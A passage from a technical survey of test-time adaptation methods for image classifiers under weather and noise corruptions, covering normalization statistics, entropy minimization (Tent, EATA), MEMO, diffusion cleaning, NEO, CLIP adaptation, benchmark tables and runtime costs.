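σ² = [N / (N + n)] σₛ² + [n / (N + n)] σₜ²

The training statistics are weighted as if they came from N images. A very large N leaves the model unadapted, and N = 0 discards the training statistics. With N = 16 and one test image, the training statistics get 16/17 of the weight, or 94%, and the test image gets 6%.

The invented edge channel from the introduction has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in clear weather, and 1.2 and 0.4 in fog. The edge of the road sign has a value of 2 in fog. If the clear-weather statistics count as 16 images and are mixed with those of one foggy test image, the mean is (16 × 2 + 1.2)/17 = 1.95 and the variance is (16 × 1 + 0.16)/17 = 0.95. The layer then outputs (2 − 1.95)/0.97, or about 0.05, compared with 0 without adaptation and 2 if the fog statistics fully replace the clear-weather ones. With 16 test images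 the output rises to 0.53, and with 64 to 1.12.

Adapting to a single image thus changes any one layer very little. It still lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 in Schneider and colleagues' tests, perhaps because small corrections add up across the network's 53 normalization layers.

A low N lets the statistics adapt to the new weather faster but makes them noisier. Schneider and colleagues modelled this trade-off with bounds on the expected distance between the mixed statistics and the true ones for the new conditions. If only the terms for the mean are kept, their lower bound is smallest when N = σₜ²/(μₜ − μₛ)². A channel whose mean has moved by a tenth of its standard deviation would need an N of 100, and one whose mean has moved by a third would need 9. For batches of fewer than 32 images they recommend values from 8 to 128, which suits shifts of about this size. The model ignores the structure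 of the network, so the formula is only a guide.

The method assumes that the weather causes only covariate shift and that this shift alters only the means and variances of the features. If the weather also changes the shape of the feature distributions, for example by making near edges strong and distant ones weak, normalization removes only part of the shift. The test images must also share the same conditions, because a mean over fog, noise and blur describes none of them well.

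In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether the statistics reflect the conditions or the objects in the pictures. In a randomly chosen layer of a ResNet-50, the statistics differed little between batches of different clean pictures but more between clean and noisy batches, even when both showed the same pictures. This supports the method for noise, and for large batches with a varied mix of objects. A batch that shows mostly one kind of object could shift the averages even in clear weather.

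### Entropy minimization: Tent

Tent, the method of Wang and colleagues, also recomputes the statistics and then goes a step further. It changes the network so that its predictions become more confident. The measure of confidence is entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the probability the network gives to category k, and the sum runs over all categories. For the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the entropy is 0.90. For (0.9, 0.08, 0.02), they are 0.09, 0.20 and 0.08, and the entropy is 0.38 after rounding. Lower entropy means a more confident prediction. The minimum is 0, when one category has all the probability, and the maximum for three categories is ln 3, or 1.10.

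Tent adjusts only the scale γ and shift β of each channel in the normalization layers, which together make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Wang and colleagues left the filters alone because the trained parameters are the only remaining record of the training data, and larger changes might erase it. For each batch, Tent works in this order:

1. It computes new normalization statistics from the batch, layer by layer.
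2. It predicts the labels and outputs them.
3. It averages the entropy of the predictions and computes how this average would respond to a small change in each γ and β.
4. It moves each γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy.

The network classifies the current batch using the new statistics, but the parameter update from that batch first affects the next one, unless the user runs the current images through the network again.

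The derivative of the entropy H with respect to the score of category k, before the network converts scores to probabilities, is −pₖ(ln pₖ + H). For probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a step that lowers the entropy changes the three scores in the proportions +0.23, −0.09 and −0.14, so the leading category moves further ahead. *CAMA* (2026), a paper on adapting models that link images and text, proves that this always happens when a small step acts directly on an image's scores. Adapting to one image on its own therefore only makes the network more confident in the label it already gives that image.

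Predicted labels can change because all images share γ and β. Suppose most foggy street signs are classified correctly with moderate confidence, and a few fall just on the wrong side of the boundary between "street sign" and "parking meter". An update that strengthens the channels used to recognize the clearer signs may move the doubtful ones to the correct side. It can also move images to the wrong side, and the method can't detect these errors because it has no true labels.

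### Why confidence tracks correctness, and where this fails

Training pushes a network to give the correct label a high probability, which tends to move clear images away from the boundaries between categories. Corruption moves many of them back towards the boundaries, where predictions are less certain and more often wrong. Wang and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100-C, predictions with lower entropy (less uncertainty) had lower error rates, and entropy rose with the severity of the corruption. This relation holds on average, but individual wrong predictions can still be very confident.

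In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested whether entropy minimization depends on images the model already labels correctly. They took ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise at severity 3 and removed the 45% that the model initially labeled correctly. They then adapted the model with Tent on the rest and measured accuracy on separate images. Accuracy rose by 10.5%, compared with 12.4% when they removed nothing. It still rose by 7.9% when they also removed every image whose true label was among the model's top ten guesses. Correct predictions therefore cannot be the main source of the gain, at least for this noise.

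Press and colleagues' explanation is that entropy minimization pulls the features of similar images into tighter clusters. Even images with wrong labels can help if they resemble each other. In experiments of up to 50,000 updates with a ResNet-50, they found two phases. In the first, the clusters tightened while staying close to the average features of their categories in clean images, and accuracy rose. In the second, the clusters usually kept tightening but drifted away from those averages, and accuracy fell. The correlation between the increase in distance from the averages and the change in accuracy in this phase was −0.79.

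The turning point varied with the data. In use, an adapting model has no clean reference images for measuring the drift directly, and the entropy keeps falling after accuracy starts to drop. One precaution is to reset the model at fixed intervals, such as every 1,000 updates.

The network can also minimize the objective in a useless way, by giving every image the same label with a probability of 1. The average entropy is then zero, its minimum. Wang and colleagues hoped to prevent this by optimizing many images together with shared parameters, but sharing does not rule it out. *ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes two shortcuts that lower entropy without improving accuracy. The network can favour one dominant category, or it can enlarge all its scores. For example, doubling the scores that produce probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) changes the probabilities to (0.78, 0.20, 0.02)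 and lowers the entropy from 0.90 to 0.59, without changing the label.

Press and colleagues doubted that larger scores are a problem in most test-time adaptation, because the final layer stays fixed. Chen and colleagues nevertheless found that the size of the scores increased rapidly when Tent adapted a group-normalized ResNet-50 to snow at severity 5. Scores can grow even when the final layer is fixed, because γ and β in earlier layers can enlarge the features it receives. To counter the shortcuts, Chen and colleagues pass the features through a small extra layer, minimize the entropy of its predictions, and penalize any difference between those predictions and the original ones.

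*CAMA* proves collapse for a special case. If the model already ranks the same category first for every image in a batch, that category's average probability is at least e^(−L), where L is the average entropy. With an average entropy of 0.1, this probability is at least 90%, and it approaches 100% as the entropy approaches zero. A model would rarely rank one category first for every image in a varied batch, but fog can bring it close to doing so.

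Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, counted the labels that a group-normalized ResNet-50 gave to ImageNet-C images in fog at severity 5. Before adaptation, the model labeled 25.5% of the images "geyser" (a hot spring that throws up water and steam), although only 0.2% showed one. After entropy minimization, it gave that label to 99.3% of them. With Gaussian noise at severity 3, the most overused category rose only from 0.2% to 0.3% of the labels, and the model did not collapse.

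Nielen and colleagues suggest that fog leads the network to classify many images as geysers, because the features of different categories merge on the "geyser" side of a boundary that stays fixed during adaptation. Entropy minimization then tightens the merged features into a single cluster, which draws in more images and makes the next update more lopsided. In their account, the cause of collapse is present before the first update. Press and colleagues' second phase can begin much later, so a model that starts with a balanced mix of labels may still fail in a long run.

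Their remedy is to weight each image's entropy by 1/(K·P), where K is the number of categories and P is the share of recent predictions that went to the image's predicted category. With 1,000 categories, an image labelled "geyser" gets a weight of about 0.004 if 25.5% of recent predictions were "geyser", while an image whose predicted category has a 0.1% share gets a weight of 1. This limits the influence of the overused label, but it assumes that the true categories are about equally common. On a motorway where most images do show cars, the weighting would also reduce the influence of correct predictions.

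### Skipping uncertain images

Another way to make Tent safer is to skip updates on images whose predictions are very uncertain. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022) introduced EATA, which labels every image but updates the model only on those whose predictions have entropy below a threshold. It also saves computation by skipping updates on images whose predictions resemble those it has recently used. A separate penalty is included to reduce forgetting.

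The threshold worked best at 0.4 to 0.5 of the maximum entropy. For the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-C, the maximum is ln 1,000, or 6.9, so the threshold lies between about 2.8 and 3.5. A much lower threshold left too few images to learn from, and a much higher one let in images whose updates reduced accuracy.

*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) offers a reason why this can help. Some images produce very large gradients, which can destabilize the model in a single step. Filtering by gradient size is impractical, so the paper uses entropy as a stand-in. The method, known as SAR, combines this filter with a search for parameter values that can change slightly with little harm.

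There are reasons to doubt how much filtering helps, however. When Press and colleagues removed images according to their initial entropy, adaptation still worked about as well. Chen and colleagues object that a threshold set for one dataset may not suit another, and that the remaining images can still push the model towards giving the same label to every image. The fog example supports the second objection, because a foggy street that the model confidently calls a geyser has low entropy and would pass the filter.

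### Test-time training with a side task

Test-time training adapts the network using a task whose answers are known, instead of the network's confidence. Sun and colleagues proposed it in 2019, with image rotation as the task. Their network has shared early layers and two endings, one that names the object and one that predicts whether the image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Both endings learn together during the original training.

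The program rotates each new foggy picture by a known angle and has the network predict that angle. It updates the shared layers to reduce the error, then uses the other output branch to identify the object. No one has to label the picture, because the program sets the angle.

The update helps only if the two tasks benefit from similar changes to the shared layers. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the classification loss and the rotation loss with respect to the shared parameters. A small step of size η that reduces the rotation loss changes the classification loss by about −η(g₁ · g₂), so the classification loss falls if g₁ · g₂ is positive and rises if it is negative. At test time, g₁ cannot be computed because the true label is unknown, so the method has to rely on the two tasks having been compatible in training.

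Unlike Tent's objective, the rotation task can't be satisfied by making the same prediction for every image. But Wang and colleagues warn that too much progress on a side task can interfere with the main one. Rotation may also be a poor training signal for some images. A round sign without writing looks much the same at every angle, and thick fog can hide the horizon that would show which way is up.

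### MEMO: agreement among altered copies

MEMO, which Zhang, Levine and Finn proposed in 2021, adapts to one test image at a time, without a side task. It makes several dozen copies of the image with random changes, such as small shifts, rotations and altered colours. The network predicts label probabilities for each copy, and MEMO averages them. It then takes one gradient step to lower the entropy of this average, labels the original image, and resets the parameters before the next image.

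The entropy of the average is low only when the copies agree. Suppose one copy gives (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) and another gives (0.08, 0.9, 0.02). Each prediction has an entropy of 0.38, so both would count as fairly confident under Tent. Their average is (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), which has an entropy of 0.78. MEMO therefore pushes the network towards giving the same answer for every copy. This assumes that shifting or recolouring a picture doesn't alter what it shows.

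Giving every image the same label is a useless solution here too, because the predictions for the copies then agree perfectly. The reset keeps such errors from building up over many images, but it also means that MEMO doesn't carry over anything learned about the weather from one image to the next. Each image requires dozens of extra predictions and a gradient step. All the copies come from the same foggy picture, so if the fog makes the network label every copy "geyser", their agreement only strengthens the mistake.

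### DDA: cleaning the image

Diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA), which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2022, changes the input image and leaves the classifier fixed. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn random noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. This model learns from clear images like those used to train the classifier.

DDA first adds enough random noise to the test picture to hide much of its fine detail, including fine corruption. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step and fills in detail typical of clear photographs. At each step, DDA compares a coarse, blurred version of the result with the same version of the input and corrects the result to keep the two close. Without this correction, the model might produce a convincing picture of a different object. Finally, the classifier labels both the original and the cleaned picture,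 and DDA averages the two sets of probabilities, which limits the damage if the cleaning goes wrong.

This procedure suits fine-grained corruptions, such as noise. Fog is mostly coarse, brightening large areas and lowering their contrast, so the comparison that keeps the object in place probably keeps much of the fog too.

With snow, the diffusion model may replace a flake with a plausible piece of the object behind it. This can help when snow streaks would otherwise cause a classification error. The information limit still applies, because the model infers the new pixels from the visible surroundings and its training photographs. It can't recover a detail that the snow completely hid, such as the one digit that distinguishes two speed-limit signs.

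Because DDA treats each image separately, it doesn't depend on the size or mix of a batch, and errors don't carry over to later images. It requires a lot of computation, since the diffusion model has to run many times for every image.

### NEO: re-centring the features

Murphy and colleagues' method, NEO, adjusts the features that a network computes just before its final scores, a list of 768 numbers per image for ViT-Base. For each new batch, NEO updates a running average of these features over all the test images so far, subtracts it from each image's features, and passes the result to the final layer. It doesn't change the image or the network's trained parameters.

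Suppose, for example, that a network computes two features for each image and uses the first as its score for "street sign" and the second as its score for "minivan". A clear image of a sign has features (1, 0). Fog adds (0, 1.5) to the features of every image, so the sign's become (1, 1.5) and the network labels it a minivan. If the features of clear images average to zero, those of foggy images average to (0, 1.5). Subtracting this average returns the sign's features to (1, 0) and restores the correct label.

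The calculation depends on the average over clear pictures being zero, because in use the model has no clear pictures to measure it from. Murphy and colleagues justify this with neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of many networks, in which the features of each category gather around one point and these points spread out evenly around a common centre. In a simplified mathematical model with equally common categories and the usual training loss, that centre is zero. Ordinary trained networks may not meet these conditions exactly.

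Murphy and colleagues tested the idea on ViT-Base with Gaussian noise at severity 5 by measuring the cosine similarity between the features of each noisy image and its clean original, which ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). The average was −0.44 without correction and 0.49 with NEO. Subtracting the true average shift, which requires the clean images, gave 0.51, so assuming a centre of zero lowered the similarity by only 0.02. A further correction for each category, which requires the labels, raised it to 0.64. The remaining difference was specific to each image, so no shared correction can remove it.

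This fits how weather affects images. Uniform fog changes all images in a similar way, while snowflakes cover different parts of each image. With the same model, NEO raised accuracy by 5.4 points in fog and by 2.4 points in both snow and frost.

The method can also fail when all the test images belong to one category. If every test image in the example showed a street sign, the average would be (1, 1.5), and subtracting it would leave (0, 0), which favors neither label. In one of Murphy and colleagues' tests, an average from a single category improved accuracy on the other 999, but that test did not cover the category that supplied the average.

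The standard version of NEO gives all past images equal weight, so after a long foggy morning it would adapt slowly to a clear afternoon. A continual version uses μ ← (1 − α)μ + αm, where μ is the running average, m is the average of the new batch and α sets how fast old images lose influence. With an α of 0.1, the weight of the morning's foggy images would halve about every seven batches. With a larger α, the average would adjust to new weather faster but depend more on which objects happened to appear in the last few batches.

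## Experiments with one unchanging corruption

Adaptation is most likely to work when the corruption stays the same and the images vary. In the standard experiment, researchers apply one corruption at one severity to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, shuffle them, and pass them to the model in batches, often of 64. They reset the model before the next corruption.

The set has 50 pictures in each of its 1,000 categories, so a shuffled batch of 64 contains about 62 different categories on average. The batch's means and variances therefore depend much more on the weather than on any one kind of object. A camera in use rarely records such a mix, because neighbouring frames mostly show the same street. So the gains in these experiments are probably close to the most that the methods can achieve.

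### Replaced statistics over all corruptions

Schneider and colleagues replaced the normalization statistics of a ResNet-50 with new ones computed from all 50,000 images of each corruption and severity, then had the network label the same images. Across the 15 corruptions and five severities, mCE fell from 76.7 to 62.2 and average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. Clean accuracy was 76.1%, so the new statistics recovered 11.5 of the 36.9 percentage points lost to corruption, or 31%. Wang and colleagues note that Nado and colleagues studied the same replacement at about the same time.

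Most of this gain requires very few images. Mixing the training statistics with those of a single test image lowered mCE to 71.4, more than a third of the full improvement. With eight images, accuracy reached 48.6%, about four fifths of the full gain. These results depend on keeping some weight on the training statistics. When Schneider and colleagues discarded them, the network needed about eight images to match the unadapted model, and its performance levelled off at 16 to 32 images.

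The improvement was not peculiar to ResNet-50. All 25 networks in a widely used public library improved, typically by about ten points of mCE.

Schneider and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with group normalization. It scored 72.4, better than the unadapted batch-normalized network (76.7) but much worse than the adapted one (62.2). The unadapted networks differ by only about four points, which suggests that training recipes explain most of the large gap in snow and frost between the two public ResNet-50s that Niu and colleagues tested. Schneider and colleagues suggest that corruption also shifts the features of group-normalized networks, but that the effect is spread through the parameters, where it is harder to correct.

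### Models with a stronger start

Researchers can make a network more robust before use by distorting its training images. AugMix and DeepAugment are two methods of doing this, and a third adds images repainted in the style of artworks. Schneider and colleagues replaced the statistics of ResNet-50s trained with each method.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Unadapted accuracy | Statistics replaced | Gain |
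|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.2% | 50.7% | 11.5 points |
| Stylized pictures | 45.2% | 53.1% | 7.9 points |
| AugMix | 48.3% | 59.8% | 11.4 points |
| DeepAugment | 52.6% | 61.2% | 8.6 points |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 58.1% | 64.5% | 6.4 points |

The gains are mostly smaller for the more robust networks, but these networks also have less accuracy to recover. If the network trained with both recipes has a clean accuracy of about 76%, it recovers 36% of its lost accuracy, slightly more than the standard network does. Training with both recipes helped more than replacing the statistics did, and the two approaches work well together. Without any adaptation, the network trained with both recipes was seven points more accurate than the adapted standard network.

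New statistics gave little or no benefit to networks trained on far more pictures. ResNeXt-101, a bigger relative of ResNet-50, improved from an mCE of 66.6 to 56.7 when trained only on ImageNet. A version first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures went from 51.7 to 51.6, and the largest version got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. Schneider and colleagues suggest that training on so many pictures had already removed the shift in means and variances. These networks still made many mistakes on corrupted images, which must have had causes that new statistics could not correct.

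Replacing the statistics can raise a network's accuracy under one corruption and lower it under another. Murphy and colleagues used a ResNet-50 that handled noise unusually well before adaptation. They adapted it with Tent on 512 images per corruption, which allowed only eight updates, so the results mostly reflect the new statistics. Accuracy rose from 29.6% to 57.4% in fog but fell from 21.0% to 14.0% under Gaussian noise. An operator who doesn't know which corruption to expect can't assume that replacement is safe for every model.

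### Estimating the damage without labels

The shift in a network's statistics also gives a rough estimate of how many mistakes it will make. For a channel with training mean μₛ and standard deviation σₛ, and test values μₜ and σₜ, Schneider and colleagues measured the shift as

d² = (μₜ − μₛ)² / σₛ² + (1 − σₜ/σₛ)²

This is a version of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. In the invented edge channel, fog lowers the mean from 2 to 1.2 and the standard deviation from 1 to 0.4, so d² is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. d² would be 0 if the weather changed neither the mean nor the standard deviation.

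The distance, averaged over the network, correlated well with the error of the unadapted ResNet-50, especially within one group of corruptions such as weather. A straight line fitted to a single corruption predicted accuracy on that corruption to within one or two points on average, but a line fitted to another corruption from the same group missed by 5 to 15 points. A camera operator could therefore use the distance to notice worsening conditions, but would need labelled pictures of similar weather to estimate accuracy reliably.

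The distance also correlated with the error after adaptation. Corruptions that shift the means and variances a lot therefore tend to do other damage too, which replacing those statistics does not fix.

The method also needs the images to share a shift. When Schneider and colleagues tried it on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds, error fell only from 78.2% to 76.0%. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that ordinary networks get wrong, error stayed above 99%.

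### The gain from entropy minimization

Tent replaces the statistics and also minimizes entropy. Wang and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-50 with shuffled batches of 64, scoring each prediction as its batch arrived. Over all corruptions and severities, the error was 49.9% with replaced statistics alone and 44.0% with Tent. The error fell to 42.3% when Tent adapted first and labeled the images afterwards.

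These errors, together with Schneider and colleagues' figures for the unadapted network, imply that replacing the statistics recovers about 30% of the lost accuracy, Tent about 46%, and Tent with labelling afterwards about 50%. The shares are approximate because the unadapted accuracy comes from a different paper, though the two papers report almost the same error for replaced statistics.

Tent also did better than the leading training methods of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on noise designed to fool it had an error of 50.2%, and adding stylized images to its training data lowered this to 47.4%. The noise-trained network beat Tent only on noise.

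On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, error fell from 40.8% without adaptation to 17.3% with replaced statistics and 14.3% with Tent. Test-time training with the rotation task had an error of 17.5%, no better than replaced statistics. Wang and colleagues took the network's predictions after adaptation in this test. Tent recovered at least 65% of the lost accuracy (26.5 of 40.8 points). The 65% figure assumes no errors on clean images, and the share would be higher with a realistic clean error. Recovery is probably easier on this milder test than on ImageNet-C.

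### Recovery in snow, frost and fog

Averages over 15 corruptions hide large differences between types of weather. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) compared nine methods on one ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of 76.1%, at severity 5, with shuffled batches of 64 and the methods' default settings. The table gives accuracy, with the recovered share in brackets.

| Method | Snow | Frost | Fog | Average of the three |
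|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 16.6% | 23.1% | 24.0% | 21.2% |
| NEO (2025) | 21.7% (9%) | 27.7% (9%) | 30.6% (13%) | 26.7% (10%) |
| Statistics replaced | 34.2% (30%) | 33.1% (19%) | 47.8% (46%) | 38.4% (31%) |
| Tent (2020) | 47.2% (51%) | 41.2% (34%) | 57.6% (64%) | 48.6% (50%) |
| ETA (2022) | 52.1% (60%) | 46.0% (43%) | 60.0% (69%) | 52.7% (57%) |
| CMF (2024) | 52.6% (61%) | 46.8% (45%) | 60.3% (70%) | 53.2% (58%) |

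ETA is EATA without the penalty against forgetting. Continual momentum filtering (CMF) also selects which images to learn from, and after each update it moves the parameters partway back towards their original values.

Every method recovers the largest share of lost accuracy in fog, as expected for a corruption that mainly lowers contrast. In snow, new statistics can correct the bleaching better than the streaks. Every method recovers its smallest or joint smallest share in frost. One likely reason is that ice crystals add strong edges in different places in each picture, and no shared rescaling can remove them.

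Tent improves accuracy by 8 to 13 points over replacing the normalization statistics alone. Selecting images, as ETA does, adds another 2 to 5 points, and CMF then adds less than one point in each type of weather. Progress on this test has slowed, though the best methods still fail to recover about 30% of the accuracy lost in fog and more than half of that lost in frost.

NEO barely helps this network, because the stored clear-weather statistics still distort every layer before the features NEO corrects. It was developed mainly for transformers.

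Recovery is greater in weather than under noise or blur:

| Method | Snow, frost and fog | Three kinds of noise | Four kinds of blur | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO | 10% | 3% | 6% | 7% |
| Statistics replaced | 31% | 18% | 13% | 23% |
| Tent | 50% | 38% | 33% | 43% |
| ETA | 57% | 47% | 43% | 52% |
| CMF | 58% | 49% | 44% | 53% |

These shares come from the average accuracy in each group. Tent gains about as many percentage points under noise (28) as in weather (27), but noise lowers accuracy far more to begin with. Under defocus blur, replacing the statistics lowered accuracy from 17.9% to 15.1%. Blur removes fine detail that rescaling a channel can't restore.

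The contrast corruption fits this account less well. Replacing the statistics raised accuracy only from 5.4% to 16.9%, a recovered share of 16%, even though the corruption squeezes the brightness range of each picture and so should suit normalization at least as well as fog does. At severity 5 very little contrast remains, so normalization may also magnify rounding and compression errors in the saved files. But ETA reached 45.6% on the same files, so they must still have contained much of the information. Apparently, even a simple change to the pixels can affect a network in ways that new means and variances alone don't correct.

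### How far the ranking can be trusted

In *SPeaR*, Dip and Etemad (2026) also tested a ResNet-50 at severity 5 but found a different ranking of methods. Their method freezes the network and inserts a small scale and shift for each channel at a few points between its stages. It updates only these scales and shifts, to lower the entropy of the predictions when the model is uncertain, with penalties that keep the predicted labels varied and the changes small.

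With batches of 256 images, average accuracy over the 15 corruptions rose from 19.2% to 45.2%. The next best method, ROID, reached 43.8%, EATA 41.8%, Tent 38.8% and CMF 38.3%. CMF was the weakest adaptation method here, although Sreeram and colleagues measured an average of 49.1% for it, the highest in their comparison.

Batch size may explain much of the difference. A run through 50,000 images has about 780 batches of 64 or 195 batches of 256, so a method that updates once per batch makes about a quarter as many updates with the larger batches. If clean accuracy is about 76%, SPeaR recovers 46% of the lost accuracy. ETA and CMF recovered more in Sreeram and colleagues' test, but the conditions differed, so this does not show that SPeaR is worse. A lead of two or three points in one paper is weak evidence of which method would do best elsewhere.

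### Adapting to each image alone

Niu and colleagues tested MEMO and DDA, which treat each picture separately, at severity 5.

| Network and method | Snow | Frost | Fog | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalization, unadapted | 16.8% | 23.4% | 24.6% | 2.2% |
| with MEMO | 25.6% | 28.6% | 32.3% | 7.4% |
| with DDA | 20.0% | 25.5% | 17.2% | 32.2% |
| ResNet-50, group normalization, unadapted | 40.4% | 47.4% | 33.6% | 17.9% |
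| with MEMO | 40.7% | 46.9% | 34.8% | 18.4% |
| with DDA | 35.8% | 40.2% | 13.7% | 42.5% |
| ViT-Base, unadapted | 15.8% | 26.3% | 47.4% | 9.4% |
| with MEMO | 25.0% | 34.8% | 55.2% | 21.6% |
| with DDA | 18.2% | 27.7% | 34.8% | 41.3% |

DDA is very good at removing noise. Without changing the classifier, it raised the batch-normalized ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.2% to 32.2% under Gaussian noise, slightly above Tent's 30.0% in Sreeram and colleagues' test. In fog, it lowered the accuracy of all three networks, and the group-normalized ResNet-50 fell from 33.6% to 13.7%.

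If the diffusion model had simply left the fog in place, accuracy would have stayed roughly the same, so it must have made many pictures worse. Perhaps it filled the haze with invented detail that the classifier then labelled with confidence. Averaging in the prediction for the original picture was not enough to prevent the drop in accuracy. Niu and colleagues point out that DDA relies on the diffusion model to turn any corrupted picture back into something like a clear photograph, which is difficult for a model trained only on clear ones.

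MEMO never lowered accuracy by much, but its gains depended heavily on the network. On the group-normalized ResNet-50, it gained about one point in fog and almost nothing in snow, and lost half a point in frost. On the batch-normalized ResNet-50, it recovered about 15% of the loss in snow and fog and 10% in frost. Niu and colleagues count MEMO among the methods that build on replaced statistics, so part of this larger gain may come from the new statistics and not from agreement among the altered copies. New statistics can't explain the gains of eight or nine points on ViT-Base, which has no batch normalization.

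### Small and large transformers

NEO works better on transformers than on a ResNet-50. With 512 images per corruption, Murphy and colleagues measured gains for ViT-S, the smallest model, of 4.9 points in snow, 4.3 in frost and 5.6 in fog. For ViT-L, the largest, the gains were 1.8, 2.1 and 4.6 points. The gain was again largest in fog, but even after adaptation ViT-S remained far behind the unadapted ViT-L, with 51.9% accuracy in fog compared with 62.6%.

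Murphy and colleagues found that on ImageNet-C, NEO was more accurate on average than seven other methods, including Tent. Their short runs favoured NEO, which needs little more than one batch of 64 images to estimate the average it subtracts, while Tent learns in small steps and had only eight batches. The ranking of the methods changed when Sreeram and colleagues ran a ViT-Base on almost all 50,000 images for each corruption.

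| Method on ViT-Base, severity 5 | Snow | Frost | Fog | Time per batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 62.2% | 62.6% | 65.7% | 99 ms |
| NEO (2025) | 64.7% | 65.0% | 71.3% | 99 ms |
| Tent (2020) | 59.9% | 64.1% | 2.4% | 231 ms |
| ETA (2022) | 71.4% | 69.5% | 72.3% | 230 ms |
| SPA (2025) | 74.2% | 72.0% | 75.6% | 588 ms |

SPA makes two altered copies of each picture, one with some of its coarse structure masked and one with fine noise added. It then trains the model to give the copies the same label probabilities as the original, using only pictures where the model is more confident about the original than about the copies.

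The adapted model reached 80.9% even under strong brightness, so its clean accuracy is presumably at least that high. If so, SPA recovered at most 64% of the loss in snow, 52% in frost and 65% in fog. These upper limits are close to the shares that the best methods recovered on ResNet-50, although the transformer's accuracy before adaptation was more than 40 points higher. Adaptation can therefore still recover a good part of the loss in a better starting model, even though that loss is smaller.

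Tent's accuracy collapsed to 2.4% in fog, even with balanced, shuffled images and a constant corruption, so favourable conditions don't guarantee that adaptation is safe. Tent mostly worked on the other 14 corruptions, where its largest loss was a couple of points, in snow.

### CLIP models

CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and both can be adapted. BATCLIP (2025) adjusts the scale and shift of layer normalization in both networks, guided by entropy and by how well the image features match the text features. Most earlier methods for CLIP either adapted only one side, for example by changing the wording of the text prompt, or stored features of past test images for comparison.

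Sabour and colleagues compared adaptation methods on CIFAR-100-C at severity 5, averaging over the 15 corruptions. The best earlier method raised CLIP's accuracy by about 7 points, from 35.8%, and that of a supervised transformer of the same size by about 14 points, from 61.6%. CLIP lost less accuracy in fog than the supervised model, so it may have had less to regain, but the paper's averages don't show whether this explains its smaller gain.

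Their own method, Drift-TTA, gained more. It adds small trainable modules to the frozen image network and trains them before deployment. The version that needs no clean images uses pairs of images, one corrupted and the other corrupted further, and trains the modules to make the features of the worse image resemble those of the better one, layer by layer. At test time, the method adjusts only the strength of each module, to lower the entropy of the predictions. This raised CLIP to 47.4% and the supervised model to 74.9%. Some of that gain comes from the earlier training on corrupted images, which methods such as Tent and NEO do without, rather than from test-time adaptation.

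Sabour and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It was 18.0% for earlier methods on the supervised model and 9.5% for theirs. A model that adapts by becoming more confident can become more accurate and still be overconfident, which matters for a driver-assistance system that acts only on confident predictions.

### Computing cost

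The slowest method takes more than a thousand times as long to run as the fastest. Niu and colleagues timed the methods on 50,000 noisy images, using a group-normalized ResNet-50 and one V100, a data-centre graphics processor from 2017.

| Method | Total time | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 110 seconds | 2 ms |
| EATA | 114 seconds | 2 ms |
| Test-time training | 3,600 seconds | 72 ms |
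| MEMO | 55,980 seconds (15.5 hours) | 1.1 seconds |
| DDA | 146,220 seconds (40.6 hours) | 2.9 seconds |

DDA takes 2.9 seconds to label an image, long enough for a car at 50 kilometres an hour to travel about 40 metres. Newer hardware would shorten these times, but DDA, which takes about 1,300 times as long as Tent, would still be much slower.

EATA was slightly slower than Tent in practice, although it learns from fewer images and should in principle be faster. Sreeram and colleagues explain that its faster variant, ETA, saves no time either because the usual software computes gradients for the whole batch even when the method discards some images.

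In Sreeram and colleagues' tests on a newer processor, an unadapted ResNet-50 took 39 milliseconds to label a batch of 64. It took 41 with replaced statistics, 97 with Tent, 98 with ETA and 160 with CMF. Tent spends almost all of its extra time computing gradients after the prediction, so it barely delays the current batch but does delay the next one. NEO added no measurable time. On a small computer of the kind used in robots, Murphy and colleagues found that NEO was the only method they tried that increased neither running time nor peak memory.

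### When slow predictions count against a method

In accuracy tests, the next images normally arrive only after the model has finished adapting. Sreeram and colleagues instead simulated cameras that keep sending images. If several batches arrive while the model is busy, it labels only the latest, and the images in the skipped batches count as wrong.

Suppose an unadapted model processes every batch with accuracy a₀, while an adaptation method processes only a fraction α of them. The method does better overall only if its accuracy on the batches it processes exceeds a₀/α. When batches arrived as fast as the unadapted model could handle them, ETA processed 41% of them. The unadapted model's accuracy averaged 18.2% over all corruptions, so ETA needed about 44% (18.2/0.41) and reached 45.6%. Under the brightness corruption, the unadapted model already reached 59.1%, so ETA would have needed an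 impossible 144%.

The table gives the percentage of all foggy images that each method labelled correctly at this maximum speed, and the averages over the 15 corruptions at three speeds.

| Method | Fog, a batch every 40 ms | All corruptions, every 40 ms | Every 80 ms | Every 160 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 24.0% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Statistics replaced | 46.5% | 30.8% | 31.7% | 31.7% |
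| Tent | 23.0% | 16.6% | 34.9% | 42.9% |
| ETA | 24.0% | 18.7% | 39.2% | 48.4% |
| CMF | 14.5% | 11.5% | 23.9% | 48.9% |

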